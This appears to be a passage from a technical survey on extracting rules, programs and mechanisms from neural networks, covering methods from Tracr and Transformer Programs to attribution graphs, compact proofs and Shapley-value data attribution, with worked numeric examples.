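| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. Researchers already know how such a network works, so they can use it to test whether an interpretability method explains it correctly.

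According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), however, compiled networks often have more layers than they need and use much longer lists of numbers per token than real transformers do, and their attention picks positions outright instead of blending them. Networks that learn the same tasks from examples may solve them differently. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) cites comparisons in which the attention of trained networks resembled that of the RASP programs to varying degrees, and matched only partially for reversing a string. A compiled program is therefore evidence that a transformer could do a task in a certain way, but not that trained transformers do it that way.

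*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trained a model to translate Tracr's weights back into RASP code. All its training examples were compiled networks, so even a decompiler that worked perfectly on those might fail on ordinary ones. Friedman and colleagues write that there is no clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program.

### Training a network that can be read back

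Researchers can instead restrict a network before training so that its trained weights correspond to a program. This is hard because a program consists of discrete choices, such as which variable to read, while training changes numbers gradually. Most methods start with a mixture of the possible choices and slowly narrow it to one.

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, by Evans and Grefenstette, introduced differentiable inductive logic programming, which learns a logic program by training a weight for each candidate clause. Suppose two candidate definitions of grandparent, "father of a father" and "parent of a parent", each have a weight of 0.5. Only the second makes Matilda a grandparent of Ted, so the system gives that statement a truth value of 0.5. The correct value is 1, so training increases the second definition's weight. After training, the clauses with the largest weights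 form the program. A few wrong labels do little harm because they change the weights only slightly. But the system needs a weight for every candidate, so templates have to keep the clauses short, and the method has mostly suited small relational problems. If the weight is still divided between several clauses when training stops, keeping only the largest changes the system's answers.

### Transformer Programs

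Friedman and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers. In an ordinary transformer, the heads add their outputs to the same list of numbers, where they can overlap. A Transformer Program keeps each output in a separate named variable. Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned rule pairs every query value with exactly one key value, and the head copies from a single position or counts the matches. The feed-forward layers become lookup tables. After training, a fixed procedure converts the network into Python code with lines such as "if the token is 4, select positions where the token is 4".

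Friedman and colleagues trained such networks to sort lists, check brackets, find names in text and classify sentences. They report that the programs performed on par with standard transformers of similar size. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that this kind of result can be misleading, because earlier evaluations counted each output symbol separately. They trained programs on nine tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was right. These are the results for the best program on six of the tasks:

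| Task | Correct symbols | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| counting occurrences | 100% | 100% |
| sorting | 100% | 100% |
| matching two kinds of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

A network can lose much of its accuracy when its choices become discrete. Partway through training, one network for addition got 90.5% of answers completely right while it could still mix its choices, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. Better training examples raised the accuracy of the final programs to 76.3% for addition and 84.2% for addition with hints.

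A perfect test score didn't guarantee a correct program either. A solver that searches for counterexamples found that the best counting program failed on a sequence of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer "seven" and so it wasn't among the possible outputs. After adding examples with larger counts, Lee and colleagues retrained five networks and found that they answered correctly on all 335,922 sequences of up to seven numbers, each drawn from six possible values. Being able to check every input is an advantage of small programs with limited inputs, and nobody could do the same for a chatbot.

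The ranking program was harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should list the numbers by frequency as 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. The code correctly counted four 4s, and its final step multiplied this count by learned weights and added the results to other scores. Without the count, 3 would have been narrowly ahead of 4 for second place, by 15.89 to 15.80, but adding it put 4 ahead by 14.35 to 7.31. A reader can follow every step of this calculation without learning how the program ranks numbers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they explained particular answers but did not recover the full algorithm.

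A final layer of weighted sums is part of what makes a network's rules hard to read. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained a network made only of AND, OR and NOT operations to tell whether a finished tic-tac-toe board was a win for ×. The network recovered the rules exactly. An earlier design used similar operations but ended with a layer of weighted sums, and it spread the rules over many units.

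### Formulas from restricted networks

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which works with numbers instead of categories. Each variable holds a single number, an attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small arithmetic module takes only two numbers as input. To read the network, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous number" or "copy the largest of the last few". They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe each arithmetic module.

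One network learned to compute the XOR of the last two bits. Its raw code subtracted 0.41 from each bit, multiplied the results, scaled the product and added several small corrections. After simplification and rounding, this became *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which equals XOR when *x* and *y* are bits.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, but only 67% accurate at dividing by three and 2% accurate at simulating a magnetic force. They also gave close approximations on five physics and averaging tasks that MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, can't handle. But the benchmark left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express. Zhang and colleagues compare the programs' accuracy with that of MIPS rather than an unrestricted transformer, so it isn't clear how much the restrictions reduce accuracy. They expect tasks that combine information from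 many positions to need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

The restrictions can also determine which program the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally took the second number and added the difference if the first was larger. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic modules, it learned to copy the larger number instead. Both programs are correct, so the data alone didn't determine which one the network learned.

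Łukasiewicz networks allow only the weights −1, 0 and 1 and keep every output between 0 and 1. A unit that adds two inputs *x* and *y* and subtracts 1 therefore computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is "and" in a logic where statements can be partly true. Without the subtraction, it computes min(1, *x* + *y*), which is "or". For truth values of 0.7 and 0.6, "and" gives 0.3 and "or" gives 1. If every unit has one of these forms, the network is already a logical formula.

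Training often fails to find a good formula. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) ran three training methods ten times each on six small data sets, and their average accuracies were between 47% and 71%. One method usually produced networks that gave every input the same answer. The best formula came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots. It assigns a robot to the class if neither its body shape nor its jacket colour has a certain value. This formula was right for 97.2% of the test cases, while the method that produced it averaged 71.4%.

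Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to wrong labels, but MONK-3 has wrong labels only in its training data. The true rule has a second clause, which accepts robots that wear a green jacket and hold a sword. That clause adds 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. The formula is exactly what the network computes, but it is therefore missing this clause of the true rule.

Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT, which applies logic to an image transformer. It adds a layer of concept units and trains them to be clearly on or off, with most of them off. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then turns the units' values into a logic program that classifies the image. The program replaces only the final decision, so it might explain that a room is a bedroom because a "bed" unit is on, but not why that unit is on. A person also has to look at example images to decide that the unit means "bed".

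### Converting a pretrained network into a circuit

All these methods need a special network. Li and colleagues instead start with two standard pretrained language models, DistilGPT2 (six blocks) and BERT (twelve blocks). They train each further to sort tweets into four emotions, then replace the whole model with logic. They believe this is the first such conversion to include attention.

In the circuit, each token has one of a limited number of *states* instead of a list of numbers. A table gives the first state for each token and position, and every block then assigns a new state using rules. The rules come from truth tables of what happens on the training tweets. In this invented example, a block decides whether a token should move to a "sad" state:

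| Attends to a crying emoji | Attends to "not" | Is the last token | Becomes "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

The shortest rule that fits is "attends to a crying emoji and does not attend to 'not'". Four other combinations never occur, so the method assigns them whatever outcome makes the rule shorter. This keeps the circuit small, but the circuit may differ from the network when a new tweet produces one of those combinations. For tables as wide as those in the real circuit, the method also ignores some observed rows that look like noise.

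Attention becomes manageable because the circuit shortens each query and key to a code of a few bits. A table of a few hundred entries can then give a score for every pair of codes. Li and colleagues tried two ways of using this to select tokens:

- *Order selection* adds up whole-number scores from the tables and keeps every token whose score is close to the highest.
- *Rule selection* has no scores. It learns an if-then rule for each head from where the original head attended, using the codes and the tokens' positions.

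They replace the blocks one at a time, starting with the last. Once the last block is a circuit, they know which differences between states it uses, so the block below only has to preserve those. After each replacement, they retrain the remaining neural blocks to work with the new circuit. Throughout, they use only the training tweets that the original network classifies correctly, which is 3,032 of 3,257 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT. They argue that a small circuit can make only a few distinctions and shouldn't use them to copy the network's mistakes.

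They tested the results on 1,421 new tweets. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word piece and ignores word order.

| | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement with network | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 74.7% | – | 77.8% | – |
| circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
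| circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| word pieces | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The circuits with order selection lose about eight percentage points of accuracy. They beat word counting, but by only 2.5 points for DistilGPT2. With rule selection, where every step before the final vote is a rule, the DistilGPT2 circuit does worse than word counting. Fidelity is low in every case, and even the best circuit's output differs from its network's on 29% of tweets.

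The circuits are also large. The DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection has 240,439 literals (single conditions or their negations), about 12,000 of them in the rules that change tokens' states, and its final vote uses 2,475 predicates. The rule-selection version has 124,172 literals and uses 281 predicates in the vote. Such circuits can be very fast because they need no multiplication. Li and colleagues estimate one or two microseconds per tweet on a specialised chip, compared with roughly one to three milliseconds for the network on a graphics card.

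### Following one tweet through the circuit

The best evidence that people can read the circuit is a worked example. The DistilGPT2 circuit correctly classifies the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as sad. In the last block, 73 predicates hold and contribute votes. The strongest predicate is that head 0 selects a token in a certain state, in this case part of the emoji. This predicate adds 127 votes to sadness and subtracts 57 from joy.

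A rule in the previous block put the emoji in this state. The rule required two heads to select a token in the same state as "cry", which also covers word pieces from "depression" and "anxiety". It also required another head to select the emoji itself, some head to select a token in the same group as "exhausted", and one head to select nothing from a further group. The circuit therefore uses the surrounding words to interpret the emoji, which word counting can't do.

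This is much easier to follow than millions of weights. But the three strongest predicates account for only about a quarter of sadness's 1,909-vote lead over joy, so the other 70 matter too. The states have no names, so a reader has to work out what each one means from the tokens it covers, as with the invented predicates of inductive logic programming.

### Is the circuit an explanation or a new model?

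Li and colleagues say that the circuit imitates the network where the network is right, and that the network's decisions become readable rules. They have some evidence that the circuit captures more than the task. On 2,000 tweets from other tasks, the order-selection circuit agreed with DistilGPT2 62.1% of the time, against 42.8% for word counting. For BERT the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. When they repeated the conversion using all the training tweets, including those the network got wrong, agreement with the network on the test tweets was slightly lower in all four comparisons. Leaving out the network's mistakes therefore doesn't seem to have made the circuit less faithful on those tweets.

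The main objection is that the process changes the network before converting it. By the time Li and colleagues convert DistilGPT2's first block, they have retrained it five times to suit the circuit above it. The resulting rules describe the retrained block, which may work differently from the original. The circuit is also trained only on tweets the network got right. On those tweets the network's answers match the correct labels, so the final answers the circuit learns from contain nothing specific to the network. Because the network's mistakes are left out of this training, the circuit would reveal little about why the network makes them.

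The results give this objection some support. When Li and colleagues replaced only the last one to three blocks, using order selection, the partly converted models were slightly more accurate than the originals, at 75.2% to 75.7% for DistilGPT2, but agreed with them on only 82% to 91% of tweets. The benefit of leaving out mistakes also mostly disappeared on tweets from other tasks, where using all the training tweets gave higher agreement in three of four comparisons. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence either way.

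The circuit is probably best understood as a new model that reproduces some of the network's behaviour. Its rules fully explain its own decisions, but the path from "cry" to the emoji to "sad" is only a hypothesis about DistilGPT2. One could test it by switching off the corresponding heads in the original network and checking whether the answer changes. It would also help to measure how often two networks trained separately on these tweets agree. If they agreed only about 70% of the time, the circuit would be as close to the original as another trained network is, but if they agreed 90% of the time, it would be much further from the original than another network is.

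## Internal mechanisms that are not if-then rules

Li and colleagues retrained DistilGPT2 to suit a logic circuit, so it is unclear how well the circuit explains the original network. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead leave the trained network unchanged and try to work out what its weights compute. When they succeed, the result is often a formula or a diagram of connected parts rather than a list of rules.

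### Addition on a circle

The standard example is addition modulo a prime, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by the prime. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and worked out how it adds the pairs it wasn't trained on.

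A clock face shows the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which points the same way as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network does this with coordinates:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle of one step. On the clock, 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1).
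2. It combines the two points with the trigonometric identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). For 10 and 3 this gives (0.87, 0.5), which is the point for 1 o'clock.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.
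4. It does the same on several circles, adds up the scores and picks the highest.

The last step is needed because, with 113 numbers on one circle, the two closest wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a little noise could change the result. The network uses five circles. Adding one to a number moves its point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 places, depending on the circle, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

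The network's scores are therefore roughly

score(*c*) = Σ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113), summed over *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it with ablations, which remove or replace parts of a network to see what happens to its performance.

| Change to the network | Loss (lower is better) |
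|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| replace its scores with the formula's | 0.00000005 |
| keep only the ten internal directions that carry the five circles | 0.00000012 |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network can't add without the circles. It does slightly better with only the circles, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. The account is incomplete for single units, since 79 of the 512 hidden units don't closely fit a pattern from one circle.

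If-then rules that test *a* and *b* separately would need one rule for each of the 12,769 pairs, because changing either number always changes the answer. The rule "add and take the remainder" is much shorter, but it doesn't show how the network adds, a method that changed during training. The network first memorised the training pairs and soon got them all right, but it failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming since about pass 1,400, which the network's outputs alone would not have revealed because the loss on new pairs stayed flat.

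### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 multiplies coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network on addition modulo 59 but kept its attention fixed. This network also got every answer right but used a different method.

The "pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a clock, for example, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, at the other end of the same line. The network can therefore get the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

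This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums differ. The formula for the scores therefore has an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the formula with this factor accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One of the network's six circles alone gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs, while three together gave it for 91%.

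Networks with more attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. But the formulas describe only a minority of the networks that learned this task, because just 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later.

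Whether clock and pizza networks follow different rules also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it.

A mechanism can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them only requires adding the exponents. The result, 3⁶, equals 1 modulo 7, as does 2 × 4 = 8. The network does this addition on a circle. As with "margin" in the loan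 example, the right terms make the description short, but here researchers had to discover them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometric addition on a circle outside transformers, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Nanda and colleagues found their formula by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks and produced programs. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

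1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights with changes that leave its outputs the same.
3. Group its internal states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Write down which state and output follow from each state and input, and search for the shortest formulas that fit.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its internal states formed four clusters, and MIPS labelled each with two bits, the output and the carry. At each position, the program reads the carry and the two input bits, outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. This is the carrying method people learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to confirm that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, not only those they had tested.

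Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the five numbers and added them.

MIPS found a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. Newer language models would probably do better. MIPS's success rate is more informative about conversion than this comparison, because Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. MIPS failed to convert the other 30 networks, in some cases because they stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, and in others because noise put a few wrong entries in the table. It could convert a network that kept a running total modulo 3, but not the ones that did so modulo 4 to 8. The Discrete Transformer has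 since extended this kind of extraction to transformers, but only to ones with special restrictions.

### Superposition and sparse features

The internal states of a language model don't form a few distinct clusters. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, measuring along its direction gives 1, and along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first concept's value remains. If two concepts are present, each gives only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

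The first unit in this example takes part in all three concepts, so no single concept explains its value. Sawant and Krejčí call such units polysemantic. A rule like "if unit 1 is above 0.3" would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate.

Researchers try to recover the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the list of numbers *x* inside a model as

*x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + error

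Each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training makes the error small while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. The directions are called *sparse features*, and a model can have many more of them than units. They are natural candidates for the predicates of a rule. Researchers usually name them by reading the texts that activate them most. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method as subjective and often incomplete.

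### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace a language model's output on one prompt back through its features. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a feed-forward layer's computation. Researchers run the prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one adds to later features and to the output. They draw the largest contributions as arrows.

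A graph with sensible names and arrows can still leave out part of the computation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "basketball" feature has a strength of 3.0. A "Michael Jordan" feature with a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "basketball" contributes 1.5, and a "sport" feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 0.8. Together they explain 2.3 of the 3.0. The remaining 0.7 comes from error terms, the part of the model's internal state that the features don't reproduce.

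A second gap is that feature graphs have usually taken the attention pattern as given, as Friedman and colleagues point out. The graphs therefore show what the model copied from the word "Jordan" but not why it attended to that word. Later work at Anthropic traces attention to pairs of features. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result is usually not simple, because the attention computation is spread over many heads.

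Gao and colleagues also note that the connections between features are noisy when measured over all inputs, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. An attribution graph explains one decision, as "Carl's income is below 35" does, but it lacks that explanation's guarantee that other inputs sharing the named features will get the same output.

### Rules for what attention does

Friedman and colleagues, who include the creators of Transformer Programs, tried to describe attention with general rules. They worked with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and looked for three kinds of rule:

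- A *skip-gram rule* activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "If … then".
- An *absence rule* suppresses it. One feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but much less if "twitter" also appears.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something occurs. One feature is more active when "games" appears several times.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all, and left out those that activated it only weakly.

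Absence rules are easy to miss when people name a feature from examples, because the texts that activate it most won't contain the word that suppresses it. To check that such words suppress features, Friedman and colleagues added them to texts that activated first-layer features. The features became weaker with each added copy.

These if-then rules describe a real language model, but each set covers only one feature of one attention head. In later layers, the conditions are themselves features that someone has to interpret. A description of the whole model would have to combine a very large number of such rules and also cover the feed-forward layers.

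### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent tangled connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had just a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

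One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the answer. Removing everything else in the network hardly affects performance on the task, while removing the circuits for such tasks severely harms it.

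Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the model should treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

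Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them to match the best models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The result is promising, but they call it preliminary.

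In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Ablations show that an explanation holds on the inputs tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 37, the 40 gets about 93% of the attention. If the other three are 39, it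 gets only 53%.

One can prove the network's accuracy without understanding its mechanism by running all 16.8 million possible inputs, but understanding it allows shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from them. A still shorter proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for their effect.

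| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points.

The length of a proof is informative only together with its guarantee. A proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, so a short proof can give a strong guarantee only if the explanation captures nearly everything relevant. If a short proof guarantees little, the explanation may be missing something. In support of this, Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length that treated attention as depending only on a number's size, and found stronger guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating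 Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation.

A guarantee can also be weak because the proof has to assume that small errors all add up, when in the network they partly cancel. If ten parts can each be off by 1 in either direction, random errors typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. In one case, Gross and colleagues' bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their networks have a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, and the problem would probably be much worse in a language model.

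### Does a mechanism count as a rule?

On a strict view, converting a network into rules requires a complete program or list of rules, with conditions that are either true or false, that can replace the network. The programs from MIPS qualify, but the formula for modular addition does not, because it adds up weighted waves and picks the highest total. Writing the formula as a few lines of code doesn't change this, because any network's arithmetic can be written as code. Attribution graphs don't qualify either, because they are incomplete and each covers only one prompt.

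On a looser view, a mechanism counts if people can follow it and use it to predict what the network will do on new inputs. The formula then qualifies, and so do the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, at least for their own tasks. An attribution graph qualifies at most as a partial explanation of a single output.

The liberal view seems better for modular addition, since under the strict view a list of 12,769 rules would be preferable to a formula that fits on one line. But under either view, the methods above can't convert a whole language model. They have fully converted only small networks trained on a single task, and the work on language models describes individual prompts, features or narrow behaviours.

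## What it means to trace a decision to training examples

Nanda and colleagues found a formula for how their network adds, but the formula doesn't show which training examples led the network to that method. Even for very simple models, the examples one finds depend on how one defines tracing.

### Four meanings of tracing

Suppose a language model answers that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, and somebody traces the answer to a web page. This could mean that:

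- the page *resembles* the question or the answer, for instance because it is also about the Moon
- the page *contains* the fact, or the exact words of the answer
- *removing* the page from the training data would have changed the answer
- the page earns a *share of the credit* when one divides the credit for the answer among all the training examples

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the Moon example to separate sources that support an answer from training sources that influenced it. A page published after training can support the answer but can't have influenced it, and it would support the same answer from any other model. Conversely, methods that estimate influence sometimes select training texts unrelated to the subject. Someone who wants to check the answer needs a page that contains the fact,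 while a developer who wants to correct the model needs to know what influenced it.

Which past applicant most resembles Ines depends on how we measure resemblance. Ines earns 37 and owes 10. By straight-line distance on income and debt, the closest past applicant is Dora, who repaid. If debt counts double, the closest is Carl, who did not repay.

### Leave-one-out effects and shares of credit

The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example *i* is

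V(D) − V(D without *i*)

where D is the full training set and V is whatever we want to explain about the model trained on it. For Ines, let V be 1 if the model approves her and 0 if it refuses. With the two-split loan tree, Dora's record has an effect of 1 and every other record has an effect of 0. Working this out for *n* examples takes *n* + 1 trained models.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies it to training data. If we add the training examples one at a time and retrain the model after each addition, an example's Shapley value is the average change in V when we add it, taken over all possible orders.

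For instance, suppose the bank has only the records of Dora, Carl and Emil, and gives each new applicant the outcome of the most similar past applicant. Dora is most similar to Ines, followed by Carl and then Emil. If the bank has no records, it refuses everyone.

| Order of arrival | Change from Dora | Change from Carl | Change from Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, Carl, Emil | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dora, Emil, Carl | +1 | 0 | 0 |
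| Carl, Dora, Emil | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl, Emil, Dora | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emil, Dora, Carl | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Emil, Carl, Dora | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Average** | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

In the last order, adding Emil's record gets Ines approved, adding Carl's reverses the approval, and adding Dora's restores it. The shares add up to 1, which is the approval we wanted to explain. Emil's leave-one-out effect is zero because Dora is closer, but he still gets a third of the credit because his record would be enough to get Ines approved if it were the only one.

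Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value with three conditions. An example that never changes anything gets zero, two examples that always make the same difference get equal values, and values for separate tests add up. Leave-one-out also meets all three, although Ghorbani and Zou write that it doesn't, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, list it among the measures that do. Only the Shapley value meets all three and also makes the shares add up to the total. The shares must do so when they divide a payment, such as the one that Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, want to split among patients who contribute medical records. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) points out that they don't have to for tasks that use only the ranking, such as finding bad data.

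The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation can require training a model on every subset of the data, which means 256 models for the eight loan records and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orderings of the examples. In their tests on data with some wrong labels, checking examples from lowest Shapley value to highest found the errors quickly. For two of the three models, checking by leave-one-out effect found them about as slowly as checking at random.

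A low value doesn't mean the data are bad in general. Ghorbani and Zou also valued patient records from 22 British health centres. The records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. The researchers suspect this is because age, the best predictor in the whole population, didn't differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham. The same records could be useful for predicting another disease or training another kind of model.

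### Simple models where tracing can be exact

A *nearest-neighbour* model keeps all its training examples and decides by majority vote among the *k* most similar ones, so anyone can list the examples behind a decision. But the list alone doesn't show how removing an example would affect the decision. Suppose *k* is 3 and Ines's nearest neighbours are Dora, Carl and Emil, whose votes approve her by two to one. If the bank deletes Dora's record, Fay takes her place and also votes for approval. No single deletion changes the outcome, but deleting both Dora's and Emil's records does.

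Jia and colleagues found a fast way to calculate exact Shapley values for these models. When only the nearest neighbour votes, the method starts with the record furthest from the applicant, which gets 1/*n* if that person repaid and zero otherwise. Each record closer in, at place *i*, gets the same value as the one just outside it, plus 1/*i* if only the nearer person repaid, or minus 1/*i* if only the further one did. For Ines and all eight records, this gives Dora 0.73, Emil and Fay 0.23 each, Hana 0.14, Gus 0, Ana and Ben −0.02 each, and Carl −0.27. Most of the computation is sorting the records by distance, so Jia and colleagues could run the method on ten million examples. Their exact method was much slower when closer neighbours' votes counted for more. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) reports an exact method for weighted votes whose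 running time, after sorting, grows only linearly with the number of examples.

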